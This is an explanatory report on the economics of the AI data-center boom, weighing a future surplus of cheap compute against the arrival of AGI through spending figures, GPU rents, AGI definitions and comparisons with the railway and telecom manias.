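# After the AI boom: a surplus of cheap compute and memory, or artificial general intelligence?

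## What are the two outcomes, and how much has been built?

Since 2025, companies building data centers for artificial intelligence (AI) have bought so much memory that phones, PCs and graphics cards have become more expensive. Memory prices more than doubled in the twelve months to October 2026, according to a forecast by the research firm Gartner, covered in *全球IT支出明年首破7万亿美元* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Gartner expects the increases to continue through 2027 and hardware prices to stabilize after that. Prices could stabilize at a high level, so someone who can put off buying a PC would want to know whether memory will become cheap once the data centers are finished, or whether artificial general intelligence will arrive first.

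Some expect the AI boom to end as the railroad and telecommunications booms did, with too much capacity and low prices for later buyers. MacCarthy (2026), in *What to Do About the Coming Glut of AI Data Centers*, argues that the present shortage is temporary and that companies will build more data centers than their customers can keep busy. Others expect the same data centers to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, at least as well as skilled people. In that case compute, the computing power AI runs on, could become more valuable, and the price of a PC would matter little compared with the change in who earns what.

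### What a data center contains and who pays for it

An AI data center is a building full of AI chips and the networks, power supply and cooling they need. AI chips, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), do thousands of calculations at once. The most powerful ones have high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside them, made of stacked DRAM, the working memory of phones, PCs and servers. HBM takes more factory capacity per gigabyte than ordinary DRAM, so each gigabyte of HBM displaces more than a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM that could have gone into laptops.

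In *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) estimate that a modern rack with 72 Nvidia GPUs and 36 conventional processors costs about $3 million. They put the cost of land, building, electrical systems, cooling and other items at another $1.5 million. Two-thirds of the money therefore goes into equipment that ages quickly. Google estimates a useful life of six years for its servers and networking equipment and seven to 40 years for its data centers, according to remarks quoted in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

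Most of the money comes from hyperscalers, the largest cloud and internet companies. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out compute to others, while Meta builds mainly for its own services. Neoclouds are smaller companies, often in debt, whose main business is renting out AI chips. The best known is CoreWeave, whose leading customers include Microsoft and Meta, so a hyperscaler can both rent out compute and rent it from others. Frontier labs develop the most capable AI models. Google owns one of them, Google DeepMind, but OpenAI and Anthropic get most of their compute from other companies. Anthropic expects to spend at least $518 billion on infrastructure over the next decade with six partners, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to MacCarthy, who cites its stock-market prospectus. Adding that sum to the hyperscalers' spending would count many of the same machines twice.

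The chips are used for training and inference. In training, a lab makes a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers until the model's outputs improve, and it pays for this work before the model has any customers. Inference means running the finished model for its users. Gartner (2025) forecast that inference would take 55% of spending on rented AI compute in 2026, though it put that market at only $37.5 billion, a small part of what the hyperscalers spend. The split matters for forecasting demand because the amount of inference depends on how much people use the models, while the amount of training depends on what labs and their investors will pay for a better model.

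### The size of the buildout

Capital spending is money spent on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power supply. A common figure for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft combined is about $750 billion in 2026. MacCarthy used it on October 27, and Morales (2026), in *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure*, gave $745 billion at the end of July. The figure fell slightly with the companies' results at the end of October. Fitzgerald added up their latest guidance and got $720–740 billion: $220 billion from Amazon, $195–205 billion from Google, $170 billion from Microsoft and $135–145 billion from Meta. Microsoft had cut its plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were delivering capacity late. The four plans totaled roughly $640 billion in January.

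From July to September 2026 the four companies spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. That was also 84% of what they spent in all of 2024, which puts the 2024 total near $250 billion and the 2026 total at almost three times as much. *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) gives the same multiple. Some of the money has little to do with AI. Amazon spent $78.7 billion in the third quarter, of which $51.1 billion went to its cloud division, and the rest of the company includes a very large delivery business.

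The companies have so far given no figures for 2027. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more", and Google expects its spending to "increase significantly". Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend a trillion dollars. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Evercore and Bank of America also expect AI capital spending to reach that level.

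Other published totals are much higher, mostly because they count more companies or more kinds of spending. Quiroz-Gutierrez adds SpaceX, which includes the AI company xAI. S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) covers those five and Oracle. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* gives the market researcher TrendForce's figures for nine companies, which leave out SpaceX but add four Chinese companies (ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu).

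A company that leases a data center for many years has in effect borrowed money to acquire it, but the lease does not appear as capital spending in its cash-flow statement or guidance. Meta, for example, holds a 20% share in data center projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and will pay rent on the finished buildings from 2028 and 2029. 张 reports in *AI资本开支暗藏“租赁账单* that Morgan Stanley analysts add such leases to the spending of hyperscalers and neoclouds. The analysts note that hyperscalers have disclosed more than $1.1 trillion of leases that have yet to begin.

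Gartner's count is the widest. It covers the whole world and includes rented compute, servers, networks, chips and devices (Gibson, 2026, *AI spend soars to unprecedented levels*). Because it includes both the price of a server and the rent customers pay to use it, the total will exceed what data center owners invest.

| Source of the estimate | What it counts | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitzgerald, October 2026 | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft | $720–740 billion | about $1 trillion |
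| Quiroz-Gutierrez, October 2026 | The same four and SpaceX | up to $828 billion | no figure |
| S&P Global Ratings, August 2026 | The same five and Oracle | no figure | over $1.3 trillion |
| TrendForce, in Telecompaper | Five US and four Chinese companies | $957 billion | over $1.5 trillion |
| Morgan Stanley, in 张 | Hyperscalers and neoclouds, with leases | about $980 billion | about $1.58 trillion |
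| Gartner, November 2026 | AI infrastructure worldwide, including rented compute and devices | about $1.6 trillion | $2.4 trillion |

Beyond 2027, the forecasters disagree about the pace of spending as well as coverage. Morgan Stanley expects growth to slow to 14% in 2028, for a total of $1.81 trillion. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs model that started at a similar level, $765 billion in 2026, but had annual spending reach $1.6 trillion only in 2031. Morgan Stanley's forecast implies about that much spending in 2027, four years earlier.

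Dollars are also a poor measure of capacity while prices are rising. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) estimates that memory and flash storage will take 47% of cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, while total spending grows by half. For every $100 spent in 2026, $47 would go to memory and $53 to everything else. In 2027, the total would be $150, with $102 going to memory and $48 to everything else. Even with the 60% growth that TrendForce forecast later, only $51 would go to everything else. Either the estimated memory share is too high, or almost all of the growth in 2027 will go to memory, much of it to pay higher prices.

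Measuring compute in electrical power avoids that problem. In July 2026 Morgan Stanley expected compute to grow from about 30 gigawatts in 2025 to about 120 in 2028, according to 钛媒体's *大摩：明年五大云厂资本开支1.2万亿美元*. A fourfold increase in three years is hard to reconcile with flat spending on everything except memory, which is a reason to treat the 68% with caution. Gigawatts matter more for the question of a surplus, since they measure the capacity that would stand idle.

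### When there is a surplus

From here on, "surplus" means so much capacity that for a year or more its price does not cover the full cost of building and running it. A falling price alone is not enough, because the price of compute can halve without a surplus if each new generation of chips does the same work for half the money.

The rack described above shows roughly where the line is. The rack and its share of the site cost $4.5 million, and Carpinelli and colleagues put its running costs at about $190,000 a year. Suppose the rack lasts six years and the rest of the site twenty, and investors want 10% a year on the whole outlay. The full cost is then about $1.2 million a year, or roughly $1.90 per chip-hour when spread over 72 chips and every hour of the year. If the chips last only three years, the cost rises to about $2.70 per chip-hour. If the owner can rent out only half of the hours,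 the cost per rented hour doubles.

On these numbers, a surplus would begin if GPU rent, the price of using one chip for one hour, settled below about $1.90. In October 2025 cloud companies were quoting between $10.50 and $16 for this equipment. Large customers pay less under long contracts, and the estimate leaves out overheads and broken chips, but the market was still far from a surplus. Even in a surplus, owners would keep the machines on if rent stayed above about 30 cents per chip-hour, which covers electricity and upkeep. Any rent above that brings in some money, even if the investment as a whole has failed.

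### What counts as AGI

AGI has no agreed threshold. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., Google DeepMind, 2023) proposes a scale instead. A system is "Competent" if it does at least as well as the median skilled adult on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills, and "Expert" if it reaches the 90th percentile of skilled adults. The paper grades autonomy separately. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It tests ten cognitive abilities drawn from the psychology of human intelligence, including reasoning, working memory and the ability to store new long-term memories.

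The same machine can count as AGI under one of these definitions and not under another. Suppose an AI writes software, keeps accounts and runs a customer service department better than people do, without supervision, but remembers nothing from one job to the next. If work of that kind made up most of the economy, the AI would meet OpenAI's definition but not the one from Hendrycks and colleagues, which gives long-term memory a tenth of the total score. An AI that equals the median professional at every desk job but needs a person to approve each step could be Competent AGI under Morris and colleagues' definition. It would not meet OpenAI's, because it is neither highly autonomous nor better than people at the work. OpenAI's wording could also cover manual work, so on a strict reading AGI might require good robots.

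Two people can therefore agree on every test result and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived. The definition given at the start of this report requires AGI to do nearly all intellectual work at the level of skilled people. That requires more breadth than OpenAI's "most", but it excludes manual work.

### Two questions, four combinations

Whether there is a surplus depends on the price of compute. Whether there is AGI depends on what AI can do. The answers may influence each other, but neither settles the other. An AGI that ran on few chips could leave data centers half empty, and an AI that never came close to replacing skilled people could keep them full if enough people used it every day. That leaves four combinations:

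| | AGI | No AGI |
|---|---|---|
| **Surplus of compute** | | |
| **No surplus of compute** | | |

Each combination needs a date, because the world could move from one to another. If a surplus came in 2029 and AGI in 2035, a company that went bankrupt in 2030 would get nothing from AGI.

People often use the word "bubble" for all of this, but it is more useful when kept for the prices of assets such as shares. Wang and Chen write the price of an asset as P = F + B. F is the fundamental value, meaning the cash the asset can be expected to earn, discounted for time and risk. B is the bubble, the part of the price above F, which buyers pay because they hope to resell the asset for more. MacCarthy instead uses "bubble" for the overbuilding itself, which this report calls a surplus.

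Share prices can fall without creating a surplus of compute. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that on October 30, 2026 the companies in the Nasdaq 100 share index lost more than $1 trillion in market value, partly because investors were alarmed by the spending plans. Compute was just as scarce after the fall as before it. A surplus can also arrive without a bubble. If a data center has a 70% chance of strong demand and a 30% chance of weak demand, investors may pay exactly what those odds justify and still end up with a building that cannot cover its costs if demand is weak.

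Failure of the technology is another separate matter, and would mean that models stopped improving or couldn't do the work people had bought them for. If progress stopped tomorrow, the existing models might still attract enough users to fill the data centers. Investors could lose money even if the technology succeeded. Wang and Chen point out that the internet became central to the economy although many internet companies of the late 1990s had been wildly overpriced. As of May 2026, they describe AI as "a real technological revolution with localized bubble dynamics". They see the risk mainly in private AI labs, application companies with thin profits and speculative data center projects, and much less in the large listed suppliers that already earn a great deal from selling chips. They are judging the prices investors have paid, so their verdict leaves open whether the rent on a chip will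 cover its cost in 2029.

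## What happened after earlier infrastructure booms?

Investors lost money on British railways in the 1840s and on American fiber-optic cable around 2000, though both technologies went on to change the economy. In both cases, investors paid for far more capacity than customers needed at the time. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at the University of Minnesota, has studied both booms through their traffic and revenue figures.

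### British railways in the 1840s

In 1843 Britain had about 2,000 miles of railway linking most of its large cities, and many engineers thought the network was nearly complete. Then good harvests and low interest rates brought investors back. A railway company needed Parliament's permission to force landowners to sell, so the mileage Parliament authorized each year is a measure of investors' enthusiasm. Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, counts 805 miles authorized in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846. By 1850 the annual figure had fallen to eight miles.

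Investors put about £178 million into railways between 1843 and 1850. Odlyzko (2008), in *Technology manias*, rounds the cost of the railway mania to £200 million, or 40% of a year's gross domestic product (GDP). In 1847 alone, investors spent £44 million, or 7.3% of GDP. By comparison, the four hyperscalers plan to spend a little over 2% of US GDP in 2026, assuming that GDP is roughly $32 trillion.

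Railway companies hired "traffic takers" to forecast revenue. They counted the coach passengers and goods already moving along a route, and assumed a railway would double the number of passengers. Their revenue forecasts in the 1830s had been fairly accurate. For the lines Parliament approved in 1845, they forecast annual revenue of 11.4% of the construction cost and profit of 7%. Many shareholders thought this too cautious and hoped for 10%, the dividend the best lines already paid.

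Almost nobody asked how much revenue railways would need nationwide to pay such returns. At the pace promoters talked of building, total investment would have reached about £400 million by the end of 1850. A 10% return on that sum is £40 million a year. With running costs at 40% of revenue, the railways would have needed annual revenue of about £67 million. Odlyzko estimates that investors were implicitly counting on revenue of £60 million, though in his 2008 lecture he estimated £30–50 million. Actual railway revenue was £6 million in 1845 and £15 million in 1852.

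Even the traffic takers were too optimistic. Construction cost about 50% more than planned, running costs took half of revenue, and revenue was 30–40% below forecast. On those averages, a line planned to cost £100,000 and make a profit of about £7,000 on annual revenue of £11,400 would have cost £150,000 and made £3,700 on revenue of £7,400. Its return would have been 2.5%, while government bonds paid close to 3%.

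Revenue per mile is a rough measure of how far construction had outpaced traffic. It fell from £2,499 in 1845 to £1,833 in 1848 and did not regain its old level until 1856. A different series in *The Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012) shows a steeper fall of 40% between 1845 and 1850. The older lines stayed busy, so the newer ones did worse than either average suggests. At the York and North Midland Railway, a shareholders' committee found that lines from before 1845 earned 7.65% on their capital, those Parliament authorized in 1845 earned 4.15%, and those from 1846 earned 0.07%.

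The railways were still a poor investment in the recovery of 1856. They took in £22 million that year on £308 million of capital, so if running costs still took half of revenue, the return was about 3.6%. Investors could expect about 4% from secured loans to businesses. For roughly ten years, then, the railways as a whole did not cover their full cost, including the return investors could expect elsewhere.

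Most of the losses fell on ordinary shareholders. An index of railway shares dropped 64% between the summer of 1845 and the end of 1849, and Odlyzko estimates that investors lost about a third of what they put in. The novelist Charlotte Brontë held shares that had risen from £50 to £120 and then fell to £20. Owners of bonds and preference shares, whom the companies had to pay first, almost always did well. Stronger companies absorbed some of the weak ones. The East Anglian Railway, which had cost twice as much per mile as estimated, became part of the Great Eastern in 1862. George Hudson, who ran several of the largest companies, had falsified accounts and stolen from his shareholders. But Odlyzko does not think fraud explains the collapse, since profits also plummeted at well-run companies that had joined in the expansion.

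People with goods to move probably gained the most from the railways. Before the lines were built, coal could double in price within a dozen miles of the mine. Railway revenue from goods rose from £2.2 million in 1845 to £11.4 million in 1856, overtaking revenue from passengers. Landowners gained too, because land near a line became more valuable. The British economy grew quickly for about 25 years from 1850, although historians disagree about how much of that growth the railways caused.

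### American fiber-optic cable, 1996–2001

The US Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened local telephone markets to competition, and new companies raced to build national networks. Odlyzko puts the investment at $150 billion, or 1.5% of GDP, with about $100 billion of it in long-distance fiber. The four hyperscalers now spend more than that in a quarter, though a dollar bought more in 2000.

Executives, journalists and regulators justified the building by repeating that Internet traffic doubled about every three months, when it actually doubled about once a year. Odlyzko, who worked at AT&T at the time, objected in *Internet growth myths* that nobody had ever produced hard data for the faster rate. The builders also applied the Internet's growth rate to the whole long-distance network, though the Internet was still a small part of it.

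Figures in Odlyzko's *What caused the telecom crash* can be used to calculate how much traffic growth should have been expected. At the end of 1997, the Internet used 10% of long-distance bandwidth and was doubling every year. Private data lines used 45% and were growing by 40% a year, while telephone calls used the other 45% and were growing by 10%. Out of 100 units of traffic in 1997, the Internet's 10 would become 160 after four years, the private lines' 45 would become 173, and the calls' 45 would become 66. The total would be 399, about four times the starting level, and traffic did grow about fourfold. If Internet traffic had doubled every 100 days over the same period, its 10 units would have become about 250,000.

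Over the same four years, the companies laid enough cable to multiply the miles of fiber by five. Engineers also learned to send many colors of light down one fiber at once, which multiplied each fiber's capacity by 100. Potential capacity therefore grew 500-fold while demand grew fourfold. Even if the network had been full in 1997, traffic at the end of 2001 would have needed less than 1% of the potential capacity.

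In *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble* (Taht, Odlyzko and others, 2023), network engineers discuss a common estimate that 2.7% of the fiber was in use in 2002. The rest was "dark", with no equipment at its ends to send light through it. Companies often leased or swapped fiber with one another, and *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001* (Hogendorn, 2004) finds that the physical building does not look excessive when only the miles each company owned are counted. But this is a count of route miles, and most of the growth in capacity came from better equipment, so a sensible number of routes could still carry far more than anyone wanted to send.

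Prices fell quickly after the telecom boom. The annual price of a high-speed link between Los Angeles and New York fell 89% in two years, from $1.8 million in 2000 to $590,000 in 2001 and $194,000 in 2002, according to Gerena's *Beyond the Turmoil*. Global Crossing, Williams Communications and Net2000 filed for bankruptcy. Worldwide, the industry had run up more than $1 trillion of debt, and Noam (2006) adds that its shares lost $4 trillion in value and its capital spending fell by half.

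Global Crossing went bankrupt because its rivals overestimated demand, even though its own forecast was correct. Its plan for a transatlantic cable assumed that traffic would double every year and that rivals would struggle to get undersea fiber, cable-laying ships and permits. Rivals who expected much faster growth got all three and built anyway.

The buyers of cheap capacity were often other telecommunications companies. US LEC, a local carrier in North Carolina, leased long-distance lines at the low prices and moved customers to its own network only when it had enough traffic to pay for it. Some buyers could buy the assets of bankrupt companies for a cent on the dollar. Households did not benefit right away, because the surplus was in lines between cities and connections to homes were still scarce. In rural areas, high-speed access could cost 10 to 20 times as much as in cities.

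Nobody seems to know exactly how long the fiber took to fill. Potential capacity at the end of 2001 was about 125 times demand, so if demand had doubled every year, it would have caught up after about seven years, around the end of 2008. O'Trakoun (2025) concludes in *Seeing Double* that demand did catch up and that the investment was not wasted. Odlyzko's impression is that much of the fiber never carried traffic, because better fiber came on the market first. Companies had often buried four empty pipes and pulled cable through only one, and some later used the spare pipes for newer cable. Odlyzko has asked network operators for data. If he is right, some of the digging was more useful than the original fiber.

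### Can a bubble be useful?

Some writers think such booms are worth having even though investors lose money. *Are bubbles good, actually?* (Harford, 2025) gives the economic argument. Competitors copy a good idea and the price falls, so most of the benefit goes to customers. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovating American companies kept 3.7% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Careful investors might decline to invest for so small a share, and a mania could then fund things that would otherwise never exist.

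In 2002, Carlota Perez, a scholar of technological change, described the usual sequence. During an "installation" phase, speculators pay for infrastructure before there is enough demand for it. A crash follows, and then other companies put the infrastructure to ordinary use during a "deployment" period. The venture capitalist and economist William Janeway calls a bubble productive when it funds useful technology and the losses stay mostly in the stock market instead of spreading through the banks.

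Byrne Hobart and Tobias Huber, in their book *Boom*, add that a bubble gets people to work on related projects at the same time. They call this kind of bubble an "inflection" bubble, in which investors bet that the future will be very different from the past. In the 1990s, Internet providers made online shops more viable, the shops bought advertising, and the advertising paid for free websites that gave more people a reason to go online. Hobart and Huber consider "mean-reversion" bubbles, such as the one in subprime mortgages, much more damaging.

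Ben Thompson applies these ideas to AI in Stratechery's *The Benefits of Bubbles*. He expects the AI boom to end in a recession and many bankruptcies, and worries that it could leave less behind than earlier booms because so much of the money goes into chips. He hopes it will leave new power plants and chip factories, along with inventions that investors would not have funded in calmer times.

One objection is that these writers know which technologies succeeded. Britain's three railway manias are a fairer test because the country and the technology were the same each time. *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) recounts how the mania of the 1830s was wildly speculative but still made money for investors. In the 1840s investors lost heavily, but the country got a rail network that it went on to use. Odlyzko told Harford that the mania of the 1860s was a disaster for investors and that it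 is debatable whether the gains to society outweighed their losses.

A boom can also leave almost nothing behind. In 2000, European mobile phone companies paid governments about $150 billion for the right to use radio frequencies for third-generation (3G) phones. That was as much as the whole American telecommunications boom cost, but none of it paid for building masts. Odlyzko describes the payments as a transfer from shareholders to governments.

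It is also unclear whether Britain needed a bubble to get its railways. Much of Europe planned its lines centrally. According to Odlyzko (2016), in *The Early British Railway System, the Casson Counterfactual*, the economist Mark Casson worked out that a better-designed network could have replaced the British one with 25–35% less track and cost. But Odlyzko suspects that Britain would have industrialized more slowly if investors in the 1840s had listened to the warnings. Bubbles have sometimes paid for useful things, but three manias in one industry had three different results, which is too mixed a record to count on for AI.

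### How similar is the AI buildout?

| | British railways, 1840s | US fiber, 1996–2001 | AI data centers, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | About £200 million, or 40% of a year's GDP | About $150 billion, or 1.5% of GDP | $720–740 billion in one year by four companies |
| Use of existing capacity | Older lines busy and profitable | About 3% of fiber in use by 2002 | Owners report more demand than they can serve |
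| Main source of money | Shares sold to individuals | Shares and a great deal of debt | Hyperscalers' own cash, debt and leases |
| Life of the main asset | Many decades | Decades, unless better fiber replaces it | About six years for chips |
| Time to absorb the surplus | About 11 years for revenue per mile to recover | Seven years or more, and some fiber never used | No surplus so far |

Full data centers in 2026 don't tell us much about the ones that will open in 2028. People who doubt that AI will end in a surplus often point out that the chips are in use. Amazon and Microsoft told investors in late 2025 that they were short of power and could sell capacity as quickly as they added it. This differs from the dark fiber of 2002, which had no customers, but much less from railways in 1845, when revenue had risen by more than a third in two years and the best lines paid 10%. The trouble came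 from the railway lines that companies had already ordered but not yet opened.

The source of the money affects who suffers when a boom ends. William Quinn, a historian of bubbles, told Harford that a crash does limited damage when banks have stayed out, as they largely did in the 1840s. Even so, Britain had a severe financial panic in 1847, and many people blamed it partly on the railways' demand for money. The telecommunications companies had borrowed heavily, so falling prices quickly pushed them into bankruptcy. In the AI boom, the hyperscalers have other large businesses to support them if AI revenue disappoints, but neoclouds with heavy debts are in much the same position as the telecommunications companies were.

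The largest difference is how long the assets last. Fiber could stay in the ground unused until customers needed it, and parts of the Victorian railways are still in use. Chips lose their value within years, although their owners disagree about how many. In the previous section's example, a rack cost $3 million and its share of the site cost $1.5 million. If demand took seven years to arrive, as it might have for fiber, the rack would be past its six-year life. The site would have 13 of its 20 years left, and its share would be worth about $1 million if it loses value evenly. Just over a fifth of the original investment would remain for the next user.

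A surplus of AI chips would also end sooner because the chips have short lives. In *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth* (2002), Odlyzko suggested treating long-distance fiber as a free resource from then on, but considered the excess optical and routing equipment a milder problem because it was becoming obsolete anyway. AI chips are more like that equipment than like the fiber. If hyperscalers stopped buying them, total capacity would start to shrink within a few years, even if no one went bankrupt.

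Other parts of the AI buildout are more like railways. Microsoft's finance chief says the sites and power infrastructure the company is adding have a life of 15 to 20 years, and a grid connection can serve several generations of chips. Power plants can supply other customers if power lines reach those customers. Chip factories can make chips for other uses. For someone waiting to buy a PC, memory factories matter more than data centers.

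Skills learned during a boom can also outlast it. During the dot-com boom, Google learned to run its whole service on cheap, ordinary computers because the specialized servers that most startups bought were expensive. Engineers who learn to run AI models on less hardware could be just as useful after a crash, though their work would also reduce the number of chips needed.

Odlyzko is unimpressed by comparisons between railways and AI. He told Harford that people in the 1840s at least understood how railways worked and what they were supposed to do. Traffic takers could count coaches on a road, but nobody has an equivalent way to count the work AI models will do in 2030. Forecasts of AI demand could therefore be wrong by more than the railway forecasts of the 1840s were, in either direction.

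### What the two cases predict

Neither crash meant that the technology had failed. Enthusiasts in the 1840s imagined a British rail network of 20,000 miles or more by 1850. The network did reach about 24,000 miles, but not until the early 1920s. Railway revenue passed £100 million a year by 1905. Investors were roughly right about how large the industry would become, but it took decades longer than they expected. A surplus of compute in 2029 would therefore be weak evidence that AI won't transform the economy later, or that AGI will never arrive.

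The builders may still miss most of the gains. Shareholders in the 1830s railways did well if they held on, but those who invested in the 1840s, and the owners of the fiber networks, mostly paid for capacity that benefited other people. With AI, other people would also have less time to use the surplus. A company founded in 2005 could still send its traffic over fiber from 1999, but anyone hoping to use cheap chips from a surplus in 2029 would need to have work ready for them by the early 2030s.

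## How would a shortage of AI chips turn into a surplus?

Companies are ordering chips and data centers for 2027 and 2028 while computing capacity is scarce and expensive to rent. If several of them build for the same customers, and those customers need less than the companies build in total, the shortage will become a surplus. This could happen even though each company's plan may look sensible on its own, as the plans for many British railway lines did in 1845.

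### From high rents to too many orders

The cycle starts with a shortage. The hourly rent for an H100, an Nvidia chip that went on sale in 2022, rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026 on a one-year contract, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that surveys the rental market and also helps arrange rentals, found that customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September.

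High rents make new orders look safe. At early December 2026 rents, a cloud company earns back the price of a B200, a chip from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, in about nine months, according to 中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026). A company that already had the chip and planned to use it for six years could misjudge demand badly and still make money. But a chip ordered today may not start earning rent until 2028, and rents may have changed by then.

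Scarcity also encourages customers to order more than they need. Suppose a startup needs 1,000 chips but expects suppliers to deliver only half of what it orders, so it orders 1,000 from each of two suppliers. Together, the suppliers see demand for 2,000 chips and order that many from Nvidia. When supply improves, all 2,000 arrive.

Customers also hold on to chips they already have. In early 2026, SemiAnalysis found that customers were keeping on-demand chips they could have given back at any time, and that some renters were subletting parts of their clusters. Neoclouds pushed prices up further by buying hardware early to avoid later increases. By late 2026, some customers seemed to have taken more capacity than they needed. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported brokers' accounts of AI startups quietly looking for someone to take over their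 machines.

A large data center often takes two years or more to build and connect to the grid. Rents stay high in the meantime, so more companies place orders. Economists have long described the same cycle in farming. When pork is expensive, farmers raise more pigs, the pigs reach the market at the same time, and the price falls.

AI chips have already been through a small version of this cycle. *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse*, by the data center services company Introl, reports that H100 rents fell 64% as supply caught up after the shortage of 2023 and 2024. Introl estimated that an owner needed $2.85 an hour to do better than the stock market and could not recover the investment at $1.65. In October 2025, the rent on a one-year contract was $1.70 an hour, close to the lower figure.

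H100 rents rose within six months of October 2025, because people began to use AI agents for programming and to generate far more images and video. Most observers had expected rents to keep falling as Blackwell chips arrived, but the low prices of that October did not lead to a lasting surplus.

### Why bottlenecks delay the test

A chip doesn't affect rental prices until it is running. First, a factory has to package the processor with its HBM, and the owner needs network equipment and a site with enough power and cooling. SiliconANGLE's *Forecasting the AI bubble* (2026) argues that these bottlenecks delay the point at which buyers have a real choice and the industry finds out whether it has overbuilt.

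Overbuilding is harder to see during a shortage. A lack of packaging or memory leaves finished buildings without chips, and a lack of power leaves chips in storage. In both cases, rents stay high and companies keep ordering. 快科技's *英伟达GPU现需求下滑信号，马斯克公开求购* (2026) reports that Amazon has not yet used $5 billion worth of Nvidia racks it bought in 2025, but gives no source for the figure. At $3 million a rack, that would be about 120,000 chips.

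Expensive memory has had a similar effect. When memory prices jumped in January 2026, server makers raised their own prices by more than the extra cost, and some operators delayed or dropped their projects. SemiAnalysis considers this one reason rents rose. If memory becomes cheaper, operators may revive some of those projects, and their chips could reach the market just as other new capacity pushes rents down.

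### How far would rents fall?

Suppose a market has 100 units of compute, all of them rented. Because rents are high, companies build another 100. By the time these are ready, demand at the old rent has grown by 40%, to 140 units, so 60 of the 200 units would go unrented at that price.

Owners then cut rents until customers take all 200 units. The size of the cut depends on price elasticity, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent. If the elasticity e is the same at every price, the new rent divided by the old rent is (140/200)^(1/e).

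| Price elasticity | Fall in rent | Total spending (100 before the expansion) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 40% | 120 |
| 1 | 30% | 140 |
| 1.5 | 21% | 158 |

Whether this is a surplus depends on the starting rent. The full cost of a chip in a modern Nvidia rack was roughly $1.90 an hour. If the old rent was $3, the new rent would be about $1.80 with an elasticity of 0.7, which is below full cost. It would stay above full cost with an elasticity of 1 (about $2.10) or 1.5 (about $2.37).

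Actual rents are much higher. On November 28, 2026, a B300, the most expensive of the Blackwell chips, rented for $10.85 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). To push that rent down to $1.90, capacity would have to be 3.4 times what customers wanted at $10.85 if the elasticity were 0.7, 5.7 times if it were 1, and almost 14 times if it were 1.5.

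These multiples are probably too high. Customers with five-year contracts usually pay less than $10.85, so the companies renting to them have smaller margins. Memory has also made servers more expensive, which raises the full cost. Even so, rents in 2026 are high enough that it would take a lot of overbuilding to create a surplus.

### Does cheaper AI raise total spending?

People who doubt that a surplus is coming often cite the Jevons paradox. In the 1860s the British economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal, because steam power became cheap enough for many new uses. On this view, people will find so many new uses for cheaper AI that the world will need more chips.

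People almost always use more of something when it becomes cheaper. The Jevons paradox also requires their total spending to rise, which happens with cheaper compute only if the elasticity is above 1. In the example, customers would have spent 140 on 140 units at the old rent. The fall in rent reduces their spending to 120 if the elasticity is 0.7 and raises it to 158 if the elasticity is 1.5.

The same condition applies when AI becomes cheaper because engineers get more work out of each chip. AI companies charge by the token, a short piece of text. If a chip produces twice as many tokens an hour and the price of a token halves, AI companies need more chips only if people buy more than twice as many tokens.

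Total spending rises in every row of the table, even where the elasticity is only 0.7, because demand was also growing for reasons other than price. A rise in AI spending after a price cut therefore does not by itself confirm the Jevons paradox.

For example, paid use of AI models rose 79% from October to November 2026, while the average price fell 39% and spending rose 8%, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026). If the lower price caused all of the extra use, the elasticity was about 1.2. But spending had risen 40% in October, so AI use was growing anyway. If use would have grown by more than 8% in November without any change in price, the elasticity was below 1. Part of the fall in the average price probably came from customers switching to cheap Chinese models such as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, rather than from price cuts on the same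 models.

Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, also reports that use has surged while spending growth has slowed sharply. He attributes the lower prices to cheap open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the business payments company Ramp, told him that the companies using AI most were slowing their spending the fastest. If cheaper AI led heavy users to spend more, these companies should have been the first to do so.

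In April, SemiAnalysis described demand as fairly insensitive to price. It argued that if users get five to ten times as much value from AI as they pay for it, rents could rise a long way before anyone cut back. That helps chip owners during a shortage but would hurt them in a surplus, since customers who barely cut back when prices rise may also buy little more when prices fall. Demand probably responds more to price over several years than over several months, because companies need time to find new uses and reorganize their work. Rents could therefore fall steeply when new capacity opens and recover later.

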